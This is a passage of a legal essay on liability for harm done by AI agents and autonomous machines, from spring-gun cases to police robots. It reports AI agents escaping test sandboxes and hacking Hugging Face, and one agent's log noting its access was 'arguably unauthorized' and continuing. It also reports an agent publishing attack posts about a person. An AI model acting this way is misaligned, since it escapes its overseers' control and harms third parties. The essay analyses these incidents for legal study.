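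The difficulty is proving the state of mind, because an agent is not a legal person and a court has to find the intent in a human, or in a company through the people who work for it. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to break into practice software, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone wanted them to break into Hugging Face. *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a legal alert by three American lawyers, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, notes that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

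They see a way round this in the CFAA's offence of reckless damage. A company might be consciously ignoring a known risk if it switches off safeguards, asks a capable model to find security flaws and leaves the model a route to the internet. The evidence of recklessness is fairly good. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent getting forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software that the agents had misused and resumed testing.

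But the recklessness in this offence concerns only the damage. The access must still be intentional, and in an undirected attack no person intends it. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that someone who starts a hacking test, knowing that agents had escaped from earlier ones, intends whatever access follows, which would be a very broad reading of "intentional". Copying a file also may not count as "damage", which the statute defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems.

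The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab" (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through thousands of computers and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Cohen and colleagues cite the case because the program caused harm without further direction from its author. But Morris had designed it to enter other people's computers and released it on purpose. He misjudged only how fast it would copy itself. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not that he intended the damage. That makes it harder to defend someone who releases a hacking agent on the internet without intending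 the damage it does, but it helps a company whose agent was supposed to stay in the test.

The British statute has an even stricter knowledge requirement. Under both sections in the table, the accused must know that the act is unauthorised. Under section 3, recklessness is enough for the harm to the computer but not for the lack of permission. An Anthropic engineer who believed that the only targets were fictional did not know that anything was unauthorised. AISI's staff knew that the internet connection was live, which puts them a little closer to the offence, but they did not know that an agent would use it to approach strangers. The agent's failure would not be a defence, because the section 1 offence does not require the intruder to get in.

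In some of these cases, the knowledge that the law requires appears in the software's records rather than in a person's mind. One OpenAI agent's reasoning log contains the phrase "This is arguably unauthorized", followed by a decision to go on. If an employee had written that note and then gone ahead, it would be strong evidence against them. Courts have barely considered whether an owner can be said to know something that appears only in their software's reasoning. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over automated cryptocurrency trading, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software. The programs in that case were simple and always gave the same output for the same input. Applying the same approach to agents would usually clear the developer, who knew nothing about the victim.

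This creates an uncomfortable incentive for examiners not to read the logs while a test runs. An examiner who reads them will learn of an intrusion and must stop it, since letting it continue would look intentional. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk assessment can rebut an accusation of recklessness, though it can also show that the company knew about the risk.

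### Harassment and stalking

The British harassment offence is the only one in the table that a person can commit without intent or actual knowledge. It is enough that the person "ought to know" that the conduct amounts to harassment, meaning that a reasonable person with the same information would think so. An operator in Britain who gave his agent a combative personality, learned that it was hounding someone and left it running would be at real risk under this test.

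The matplotlib case would still be a weak prosecution. The agent published a second post about the dispute, so there may have been two occasions. But the law also requires that the accused *pursued* the course of conduct, and a man who neither wrote nor read the posts barely did so. By his account he learned of the trouble afterwards and told the agent to "act more professional", and Shambaugh found no further attacks after the apology. Under the American statute the case fails sooner, on the requirement that the operator intended to harass or intimidate. If Shambaugh's 20 per cent scenario is true and the operator ordered the post, he might have had that intent, but a prosecutor would still have to show serious distress and overcome constitutional protection of speech. A civil claim for defamation is a separate question.

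In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that to be convicted of threatening violence, a person must at least have consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat. An operator who never sees his agent's message can hardly have considered how it would sound, but he might have disregarded the risk if the agent had threatened people before.

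### New rules and the first lawsuits

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a general AI statute passed in 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person to harm himself, harm someone else or commit a crime. Building a chatbot to talk teenagers into suicide would violate it. This is narrower than a ban on building AI to cause harm or crime, which is how people sometimes describe the act. The provision appears not to cover an agent that does the hacking itself, because the agent isn't encouraging a person to do anything. The intent requirement would also exclude attacks that nobody directed. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the violator 60 days to fix the violation. The act also protects a company that finds a violation through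 its own adversarial testing.

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies may now face legal risks that did not exist a few months earlier. The order can make prosecution more likely, but prosecutors must still prove the same elements of the offence.

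Officials pursuing OpenAI have mostly used laws that don't depend on criminal intent. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to examine whether its safety controls broke consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Fifteen Republican state attorneys general had opened their own inquiry by early August (Whitford, 2026, *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*). In September a lawsuit asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, on the ground that the company is responsible for their conduct. OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

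In the largest case so far, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for public nuisance and unfair competition. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint lists more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which the company had disclosed. Not all of them were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. In one alleged incident, on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent got out of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in.

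Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed test environment (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). Foreseeability is far easier to prove than intent. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant and a court order to end the nuisance. The order matters more, because the penalties would be small for OpenAI unless the court counts a great many violations.

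### Hitting back automatically

A company under attack might want to use its own agent to break into the attacker's machines and delete stolen files or shut the machines down. In the United States and Britain this is generally a crime for private parties. The CFAA exempts authorised law enforcement and intelligence work, but neither it nor the Computer Misuse Act contains an exception for self-defence. American lawmakers introduced a bill in 2017, and again in 2019, to give victims a limited defence for entering an attacker's network, but neither version passed. A defendant could try to rely on the general law of self-defence, but would struggle to show that breaking in was necessary, because a company can usually block the connection or unplug the server.

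The July attack also shows why lawmakers have hesitated to allow counter-attacks. OpenAI's agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, then attacked Hugging Face partly from there. A program that struck back at the apparent source would have damaged the Modal customer, who was also a victim. An automatic counter-attack would have had only seconds to identify the attacker. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not publicly identify them as its own until 21 July.

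Defensive software may act by itself on its owner's network, where it can cut connections, lock accounts or feed an intruder fake files. If it enters someone else's computer, the owner can't claim he lacked intent, as a developer can when an agent does something unintended. He installed the program to get into other people's machines, and he knows they haven't given him permission. Under the British act, he doesn't need to have had a particular computer in mind.

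## May an owner leave a device to use force in their absence?

The oldest law on machines that hurt people unattended grew out of the guns landowners set to shoot trespassers, and it still governs Case B, the holidaymaker's sentry above the back door. In England and most of the United States, an owner may leave out a device that deters an intruder or hurts him slightly, but not one likely to kill or maim him. The exceptions and the reasons for the rule vary from place to place, and a clever enough machine would overcome some of those reasons but not others.

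### Three spring guns

English landowners used to set spring guns in their woods, which fired when a poacher walked into a wire. North Herts Museum's *Man Traps and Spring Guns at Burymead* notes that the landowners and their staff were sometimes the victims. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man who trod on such a wire lost his claim for damages because he had known there were spring guns in the wood. The American law scholars Bohlen and Burns report in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (1926) that the decision caused fierce protest. In 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to kill or seriously injure a trespasser.

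The shooting in *Bird v Holbrook* (1828) happened before that act. Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth £20 or more, he set up a gun with wires running across the beds and paths at about shin height. He put up no notice, and asked someone who knew about the gun to keep quiet so that the thief would not stay away. Bird, aged nineteen according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, climbed in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him badly above the knee.

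The court decided in Bird's favour. Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in *Ilott v Wilkes*, relied mainly on the missing notice, which suggested that Holbrook wanted to injure trespassers and not merely deter them. Justice Burrough reasoned more broadly that even if Holbrook had been there, he would not have been allowed to detain Bird, and "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

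The best-known American case is *Katko v. Briney* (1971), reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. They tied a shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Katko, a petrol station attendant who had already taken old bottles and fruit jars from the house, came back for more. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and blew away part of his shin bone.

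Katko pleaded guilty to theft and paid a $50 fine. He then sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It approved the trial judge's instruction that a spring gun is justified only against someone who is committing a violent felony or one punishable by death, or who is endangering human life. Justice Larson dissented. He thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys had meant to hurt anyone, since they said they only wanted to scare intruders, and he objected to a burglar collecting punitive damages. The couple sold 80 of their 120 acres to pay. Amid the angry reaction, legislators in several states proposed "Briney bills" to strengthen owners' rights, though not all passed.

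The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974) was a criminal case, unlike Bird's and Katko's suits for damages. Don Ceballos lived above his garage. After someone tried to force the garage doors, he mounted a loaded pistol inside and wired it to fire if a door opened a few inches. Two days later, while he was out, an unarmed 16-year-old called Stephen removed the lock with a crowbar, and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the judge put him on probation.

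Ceballos argued that because he could lawfully have shot a burglar in person, he could lawfully set a pistol to do so in his absence. All seven judges refused to apply this reasoning in criminal law. They added that he would lose even if they did, because nobody except the two boys was on the premises, so the break-in threatened nobody's life.

### What the owner could have done in person

Burrough's sentence contains the owner-present test, under which a device may do only what its owner could lawfully do in person. Bohlen and Burns doubted that this was ever a strict common-law principle, because courts let owners put up barbed wire and spiked railings that scratch harmless trespassers whom the owner could not lawfully scratch by hand. The owner-present test nevertheless became the standard American test for deadly devices.

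The test's usual wording comes from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of court-made injury law that judges often follow. It is published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 85 of the second edition, an owner is not liable if his device kills or maims an intruder whose intrusion is *in fact* one that the owner could lawfully have stopped with such force in person.

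Because of the words "in fact", an owner who leaves a device to use force cannot rely on the defence of honest and reasonable mistake. Suppose a lodger who has lost his key climbs through a window at two in the morning with a tyre lever in his hand. An owner who wakes up, takes him for a violent burglar and shoots him may have that defence. If a spring gun shoots the lodger, the owner is liable, however much the lodger looked like a burglar.

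Bohlen and Burns explain why the law excuses a mistake made by a person defending himself but not one that results from using a device. A person who claims self-defence must show that he believed he was in danger and that the danger looked real. Requiring both protects innocent intruders, because somebody on the spot may notice that the intruder is wearing pyjama trousers or recognise his voice. Nobody is there to do this when a spring gun fires, so in *State v. Green* (South Carolina, 1921) the court held an owner responsible for a killing in an unoccupied house even if the circumstances would have misled him too had he been there.

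Some courts also use the owner-present test in criminal cases. Casebriefs' *Bishop v State* summarises a Georgia murder conviction in which the accused had rigged a gun in a trailer after several break-ins, and the gun killed an acquaintance. The court held that nobody may kill with a device unless they could have justified the killing had they done it in person.

### A ban on the device itself

The California judges gave a different reason for refusing to excuse trap guns. An owner who is present may realise that he does not need to shoot, but deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion". Children, firefighters and police officers may also enter the building. In Virginia in the 1920s, a shopkeeper's spring gun killed a policeman who set it off while checking that the shop door was locked, and the courts upheld the shopkeeper's murder conviction.

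The judges also borrowed an argument from the commentary to the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's proposed criminal statute. Under the owner-present test, two people could set identical guns on identical doors, and one could be guilty and the other innocent depending on who opened the door, though neither could have known when setting the gun whether he was breaking the law.

Section 3.06(5) of the code therefore makes the device itself the test. An owner may use a device to protect property only if he meets three conditions:

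- He has not designed it to cause death or serious injury, and does not know it to create a substantial risk of either.
- Using it is reasonable in the circumstances as he believes them to be.
- People customarily use such devices for this purpose, or he takes reasonable care to warn probable intruders.

England reached a similar rule by statute. Section 31 of the *Offences Against the Person Act 1861* makes it a crime to set a spring gun, man-trap or "other engine" calculated to kill or seriously injure, intending it to do so to a trespasser or anyone else who comes into contact with it. Setting the trap with that intent is an offence even if nobody ever walks into it. The section is still in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Parliament kept an exception from the 1827 act for devices set inside a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise to protect the house.

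Whether the section covers a robot could depend on the meaning of "engine". LCCSA's *R v Nigel Philip Cockburn* (2008), a case note from a London solicitors' association, describes a spiked metal object that swung down at whoever opened a shed door. The Court of Appeal held that it was an engine. But the judgment, published by The National Archives, also describes an earlier case in which electrified wires fell outside the section because the court read "engine" as a mechanical contrivance. The prosecution in that case had more or less conceded the point. A motorised gun turret is surely mechanical, but on that reading the section might not cover a sentry that electrocutes people through a door handle.

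### Would a good enough machine be lawful?

In *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, Meyerowitz (2019) asked what *Katko* means for guard robots. No court seems to have answered that question for a machine that classifies people before using force.

The owner-present test would allow such a machine if it were good enough. For example, a sentry might detect a man with a knife on the landing while a family sleeps upstairs, order him to stop, and shoot only when he runs at a bedroom door. A parent in the doorway could lawfully have fired, so the test would let the sentry fire too. The test doesn't limit the kind of machine or how far away the owner can be.

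The *Model Penal Code* does not justify the same shot as a defence of property, because its first condition concerns what the device is designed to do. A sentry that had never made a mistake would fail that condition, just as a shotgun tied to a bed would. The parents might still claim that they were defending their lives, but they would be arguing for a right to use force without seeing the threat, which the California judges clearly did not want to encourage.

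Even under the owner-present test, a sentry that made no mistakes could almost never lawfully shoot anyone in an empty house, because most courts now allow deadly force only to protect people. In an occupied house, the owner would be liable for each of the machine's mistakes. Bohlen and Burns thought there was room to argue for more leniency there, by analogy with a man who shoots at a murderous attacker and hits a passer-by, but they found no case to support it.

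The ban is harder to assess because its supporters have given several reasons for it. Bohlen and Burns, whose examples were barbed wire, spikes and spring guns, wrote that a device cannot tell a lawful visitor from an intruder, choose how much force the occasion needs, or give the warning the law usually requires. A modern sentry can give a warning through a loudspeaker, release a short burst of spray before a long one, and tell some visitors from others. If these were the only reasons for the ban, engineers could overcome them one at a time.

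Greater accuracy would not give a machine "mercy". A householder who has every right to shoot may still see a frightened sixteen-year-old and lower the gun. A more accurate machine would only be better at judging whether the owner *may* shoot. Someone could program it to hold fire in some lawful cases, but then it would be following a general instruction, and nobody would have looked at the boy. The commentary's point about luck also still applies after most improvements, since the owner has to decide whether to switch the sentry on before he knows who will come. The case for the ban is therefore stronger than the case against it for lethal devices. It is weaker for a device that causes ten minutes of stinging eyes, and the *Model Penal Code* permits such devices on conditions.

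After 1827 some English landowners bought a "humane" man-trap with no teeth, which held a poacher by the leg until the owner or a gamekeeper arrived with the key. A person then decided what happened next. A modern owner who copied the idea by locking an intruder in might face a claim for false imprisonment, but the intruder would still be alive.

### Dogs choose whom to bite

The law has long allowed guard dogs, which choose whom to attack. A dog can tell its owner from a stranger, which a spring gun cannot do, although Bohlen and Burns remark that even a watchdog recognises only the most frequent lawful visitors. Despite this difference, section 516 of the second *Restatement* lets an owner use a watchdog to protect property only to the extent that he could use a mechanical device.

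British law relies more on the handler. The Guard Dogs Act 1975 forbids using a guard dog on business premises unless a capable handler is there and in control of it, or the dog is tied up so that it cannot roam. Each entrance must also have a warning sign. The act does not cover homes or farmland. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 excuses an owner whose dog attacks a trespasser inside the owner's home. An owner who wrongly believed the victim was a trespasser can rely on that belief only if the owner was present at the time. Parliament's rule for dogs is much the same as the South Carolina court's rule for guns.

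A police dog has a handler nearby but may still find and bite someone the handler cannot see. In *Robinette v. Barnes* (1988), a federal appeals court considered the death of a burglary suspect who had hidden in a dark car dealership in Nashville. An officer called out a warning and sent in his dog, which found the man under a car and bit him in the neck. The court held that using a properly trained police dog is not deadly force, because such dogs rarely kill.

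British law lets a guard dog roam a warehouse only when a handler can call it off. A supporter of armed sentries could fairly say that the law therefore accepts an animal that judges no better than a good camera. But if legislators treated robots like dogs, the guard robot in the warehouse could patrol with its pepper spray only while a guard was on site and in control, so it would be a supervised weapon. The comparison supports Case B even less, because the householder is away on a beach.

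### The home sentry, with spray and with a gun

Suppose first that the sentry holds irritant spray, as in the original example.

1. **Could it kill or maim?** Pepper spray normally causes pain and temporary blindness, so it passes the *Model Penal Code*'s first condition. A large canister in a small porch might not, particularly if the householder knows that someone with asthma has a key.
2. **Would something milder do?** Section 77 of the second *Restatement* requires an owner to believe reasonably that only the force used will keep the intruder out. He must also ask the intruder to leave first, unless that would be useless or too dangerous. A sentry that sprays the moment the door opens skips the request. A better design would switch on the lights, tell the person to leave and spray only someone who stayed.
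3. **Did people know about it?** Few householders use spray sentries, so the owner cannot rely on custom and needs a warning. As the intruders come at night, it should be one they can read in the dark.
4. **Who came in?** If it was a thief, an American householder who has taken care over the first three steps is probably safe. The neighbour who smelled gas is not a trespasser, because the law allows people to enter in an emergency. Bohlen and Burns found no case of a dangerous device across a normal entrance, but thought the owner should be liable to a lawful visitor unless he had made sure that the visitor knew about it. A back door is a normal entrance.

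A British householder would commit an offence merely by having the sentry, because the Firearms Act 1968 prohibits weapons designed to discharge a noxious liquid or gas.

In California, a householder whose sentry wounds a burglar with a pistol commits a crime, as Ceballos did, because nobody is at home to protect. Under the *Model Penal Code*, he cannot justify the shooting as defence of property. If the pistol kills a neighbour, he faces prosecution for murder or manslaughter almost anywhere, and the neighbour's family can sue him.

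The thief's own claim for damages is less certain. Katko won his, but the farmhouse had stood empty for years. The second *Restatement* also permits deadly force when nothing else would prevent a felony that involves breaking into a dwelling. Read with section 85, this could protect a householder whose rigged pistol shoots an actual burglar while the family is away for two weeks. The Supreme Court of California noticed the difference and refused to follow the *Restatement*, citing the supreme value of human life.

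In England, the exception for dwellings at night would seem to protect him from the man-trap offence if a timer armed the pistol only between sunset and sunrise, but not if he left it armed all day. Even with the timer, he could still face prosecution for wounding or killing someone, and would then have to rely on the ordinary defence of reasonable force. Since 2013, English law has given householders more leeway, so that disproportionate force may be reasonable if it is not grossly disproportionate. This applies only to someone who is in the dwelling when he uses the force.

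### May a person fight back?

The neighbour in the doorway also has rights. In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (2015), an American law review article, Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo think it obvious in most cases that a person may use force against a robot that is physically attacking them. Proportionality is easy to satisfy because the robot is only property. The neighbour may smash the sentry with a spade to avoid being pepper-sprayed, but he could not hit a security guard on the head with it for the same reason.

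A person can claim self-defence only against unlawful force, or what they reasonably believe to be unlawful force. The gunman in Case A cannot claim it for shooting at the police robot if the officer steering it is acting lawfully. In Case C, a staff member whom the drones have mistaken for the gunman could claim self-defence for knocking one out of the air.

Froomkin and Colangelo spend most of the article on threats that are harder to judge. Someone who sees a drone over the garden often cannot tell whether it is armed, filming or delivering a parcel. The law judges people by what they reasonably believed, and Froomkin and Colangelo argue for a broad right to act against drones that seem to be spying, because a drone can leave with its recordings long before a court can act. They add that as long as drones are new and frightening, a violent response may count as reasonable even when the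 threat is slight or imaginary. To reduce such mistakes, they propose banning armed robots and requiring lights, markings and identity chips that show what a robot can do and who owns it.

In July 2015, a Kentucky man, William Merideth, used a shotgun to shoot down a drone that he said was hovering over his property, where his daughters were sunbathing. A local judge dismissed the criminal charges. The drone's owner, David Boggs, disputed where it had been flying and sued in federal court, which dismissed the case in 2017 without deciding whether Merideth had been entitled to shoot.

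There are strong reasons against a broad right to shoot down drones. Shot that misses a drone can land on other people or property, and so can a drone that is hit. The Federal Aviation Administration counts drones as aircraft, and a federal statute makes it a crime to destroy an aircraft. Jamming a drone's radio link is also illegal. The argument that people are unfamiliar with drones is weaker now too, because a drone overhead may be a police drone on its way to a car crash.

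The proposal for identification is now partly in effect. American rules require most drones to broadcast a serial number and their position, though only the authorities can match the number to an owner. The broadcast does not include whether the drone is armed, which a frightened person most needs to know. When almost no civilian drones carried weapons, someone who shot at one and claimed to have feared for his life was unlikely to persuade a jury. Each armed drone that a school or police force flies makes it a little more reasonable to fear any drone, including an unarmed one.

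## May police let a robot decide to use force?

Courts often judge a householder's device by what he could lawfully have done in person. Police officers have wider powers, because they may pursue and arrest people and sometimes shoot to protect others, but they also have duties he lacks, such as trying to talk before they use force. No worldwide treaty expressly forbids police to use a weapon that picks its own target, but human rights law makes it very hard to use one lawfully. American constitutional law is more permissive, mainly because courts ask whether an officer acted reasonably, not whether she had a milder option.

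### The human rights rules on police force

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds most countries, provides that nobody may be "arbitrarily deprived of his life". The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, interprets the treaty. Its *General comment No. 36* (2019) explains that a killing can be arbitrary even where national law allows it, for example because it was unjust, unpredictable, unnecessary or disproportionate.

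The practical rules are in the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a UN crime congress adopted in 1990. They are not a treaty, but Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* notes that lawyers widely regard many of their key norms as binding. Under these principles:

- Officers must try non-violent means first, and use force only if those fail or have no prospect of working.
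- They may fire a gun at someone only to deal with a grave danger to life or of serious injury. This covers self-defence, defence of others, preventing a very serious crime, and arresting a dangerous person or stopping his escape. Even then, less extreme means must be insufficient.
- They must normally identify themselves and give a clear warning before firing.
- They may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

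The 1990 principles gave little detail on weapons such as Tasers and pepper spray, so the UN human rights office and outside experts spent two years preparing the less-lethal weapons guidance, with help from the Geneva Academy. Less-lethal force must also be necessary and proportionate, and someone must be accountable for it.

In General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee wrote that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on the state but does not ban the weapons.

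The Committee was firmer about protests. Its General Comment 37 (2020) states that police "must never" use fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force on people at an assembly without meaningful human intervention. The rule applies only to assemblies and only to lethal force. The draft had covered "lethal or less-lethal force", according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019). UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019) reported that the experts wanted to prohibit both kinds of weapon even though neither was available yet. The Committee dropped "less-lethal" before it adopted the final text, and it is unclear why.

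A robot that decided by itself to pepper-spray marchers would therefore fall outside the express ban, but the ordinary rules in General Comment 37 would still apply. Police must give a warning, use the least force that will work and, as far as possible, direct it only at violent people. They should not use force likely to cause more than negligible injury on people who resist only passively, such as protesters who sit down and refuse to move.

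The Committee allows police to use remotely controlled weapons at assemblies "only with great caution", because they may escalate tensions. Christof Heyns, the South African law professor who drafted the comment, told his colleagues that drones might be tolerable in a hostage-taking. He also reported strong opposition to dropping tear gas on crowds from helicopters. Police in Haryana did something similar with drones in 2024. Under the comment, police may use tear gas only as a last resort, after warning the crowd verbally and giving people time to leave.

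### Why the critics conclude that an autonomous robot cannot comply

Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016, argued that human rights law depends on human reasoning and interaction, so a person has to consider each case before anyone uses force. He first raised the problem of autonomous weapons at the UN in 2013. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), he urged the UN Human Rights Council to remain engaged with it.

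Amnesty International relies on his work, as does Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. To follow their argument, suppose the robot outside the barricaded man's flat in Case A had no operator, and the man opened the door with a pistol in his hand.

1. **Is force necessary?** He may be about to shoot or about to give up the gun. A camera can detect the pistol, but Human Rights Watch doubts that software can read his tone of voice and expression well enough to tell which. He may also not know how to behave in front of a machine, and the robot could mistake his fear for aggression.
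2. **How much force is proportionate?** An officer would consider his mental state, his demands and what he has done so far. Programmers can't foresee every combination of these. Heyns thought robots good at quantitative questions but poor at the qualitative judgements that decisions about human life often require.
3. **Has everything else failed?** An officer would try to talk him down by appealing to his reason, his feelings and his interests. Human Rights Watch saw little prospect in April 2025 of a machine that could defuse a standoff as a person can.
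4. **Is force still necessary a second later?** Amnesty International argues that a machine with fixed instructions cannot keep reassessing the situation as police must. A machine that adapted to small changes in the man's behaviour could do so, but nobody could predict what it would do, so it would be outside meaningful human control.
5. **Who answers for it?** The 1990 principles make superior officers responsible if they knew, or should have known, of unlawful force and failed to stop it. They can hardly know this in advance about a machine that nobody can predict.

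Human Rights Watch concludes that an autonomous weapon's use of force would be arbitrary, and therefore unlawful. Amnesty International draws the same conclusion about less-lethal weapons and proposes a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. Police use weapons almost exclusively on people, so such a ban would effectively end autonomous force in policing.

### Which objections would survive a better machine?

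The first and third steps depend most on current technology. Human Rights Watch says that a machine might miss important clues "at least at this point", but also predicts that no machine will ever read people as well as people do. The prediction may be right, but it is about engineering, and better engineering could disprove it. The claim about persuasion looks the most likely to be disproved. Software can already hold a fluent conversation, and a robot with a loudspeaker could talk to the man all night without getting tired or angry. It might still fail to persuade him to put down the pistol, and nobody has published a test of that in a real siege.

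The man would also be confused by a robot that an officer was steering, although she could reduce his confusion by speaking to him herself.

Machines feel no compassion, and Human Rights Watch thinks compassion helps to restrain officers. But the organisation accepts that the right to life does not specifically require it. Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines also lack the instinct for self-preservation, so they can be more cautious than a frightened human. *Humanity at the Crossroads* (Ali and Ramamurthy, 2025) reports this argument about soldiers but rejects autonomous weapons for both war and policing. The argument is stronger for police, who sometimes shoot because they fear for their own lives, whereas a robot could wait until a suspect actually raised a pistol.

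Amnesty International's dilemma about predictability seems to apply to any machine, and it also applies to people, since a good officer adapts to what she sees and her chief cannot predict exactly what she will do. The law tolerates this because she can explain herself afterwards and a court can punish her. The dilemma is therefore an argument about accountability. General Comment 37 supports the critics on this point, because it requires those who use force to be accountable for each use. A legislature could try to meet that requirement by making the chief who deploys the robot answer for everything it does, which raises the question of whether such liability would be fair to the chief.

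The claim that only a human may decide to use force would, if correct, rule out every machine, however accurate. The 1990 principles give it some support, since they refer to "law enforcement officials" throughout and call for training in police ethics and negotiation. But the drafters had little reason to consider machines that decide, so their wording is weak evidence that they meant to exclude them. The word "unless" in General Comment 36 also suggests that the Committee thought a lawful autonomous weapon was at least conceivable. The strongest support for the claim is the moral argument from human dignity, which Human Rights Watch considers valid even for a machine that never makes a mistake.

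Bonnie Docherty, the report's lead author, has answered the argument that police officers break these rules too. In Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), she says replacing them with machines would be worse, because people are able to uphold human rights and machines are not. She assumes that a machine cannot comply, which is the point in dispute. If a robot used unlawful force less often than officers do, fewer people would be wrongly shot, and an opponent would have to explain why having a human decide mattered more.

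The self-defence rule lets police shoot to save their own lives. A robot is not alive, so however good its judgement, it could fire only to protect somebody else. The same is true of a remote-controlled robot whose operator is out of the attacker's range.

The critics' claim that no machine could ever comply is therefore less well supported than their claim that present machines cannot. General Comment 36 requires proof that an autonomous weapon conforms with the right to life, and no police force has published such proof.

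### What American courts require

The United States has ratified the Covenant, but with a declaration that its main articles do not take effect in American courts without further legislation. People injured by American police usually sue under the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Shooting a suspect counts as a seizure. Most of the rules come from three Supreme Court decisions.

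*Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose after a Memphis officer shot Edward Garner, an unarmed 15-year-old, as he climbed a fence after a burglary in which he had taken a purse and ten dollars. Tennessee law let police use any necessary force to stop a fleeing felon. The Court held that an officer may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if it is necessary to prevent escape and the officer has probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. The officer should also warn the suspect if possible.

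*Graham v. Connor* (1989) concerned Dethorne Graham, a diabetic man who hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Other officers handcuffed him, ignored his explanation and left him with injuries including a broken foot. The Court held that judges must assess force from the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene" and without hindsight. They consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. They must also take into account that officers often make split-second decisions in tense, uncertain conditions.

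*Barnes v. Felix* (2025) requires courts to consider all the circumstances of a police use of force, including what happened before it. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid road tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the door sill and shot him dead within seconds. The lower courts had looked only at the moment when Felix was clinging to a moving car and in obvious danger, an approach the Supreme Court unanimously rejected. The Court did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger should count against him.

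None of these cases requires police to use the mildest means available. In *Plakas v. Drinski* (1994), a federal appeals court considered the fatal police shooting of a man who had charged at an officer with a fireplace poker. His side argued that police could have used spray or a dog. The court answered that the Constitution does not require officers to try every feasible alternative before force becomes justified. Under the 1990 UN principles, a workable alternative would have been a reason to find the shooting unlawful.

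### When no officer is in danger

The American rules assume that the officer is there and may be hurt. In their article on police robots, Isaacs and colleagues distinguish rules that restrain police from rules that empower them. They think most restraints should apply to robots unchanged, because an arbitrary search harms a person just as much when a robot does it. But many powers exist because officers face danger. When police stop someone, for example, they may pat the person down for weapons, but a robot has no need to.

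This changes the reasonable-officer test most when the operator is the only person who might have been in danger. Suppose the barricaded man in Case A reaches into his waistband. An officer standing two metres away could be killed if she waits to see what he pulls out, and a court may well excuse her for shooting. If she is steering the robot from the street, she can wait, because the worst result is a damaged robot. Isaacs and colleagues argue that a person who fires at officers may give them a reason to use force, but that firing at a robot hardly gives them one.

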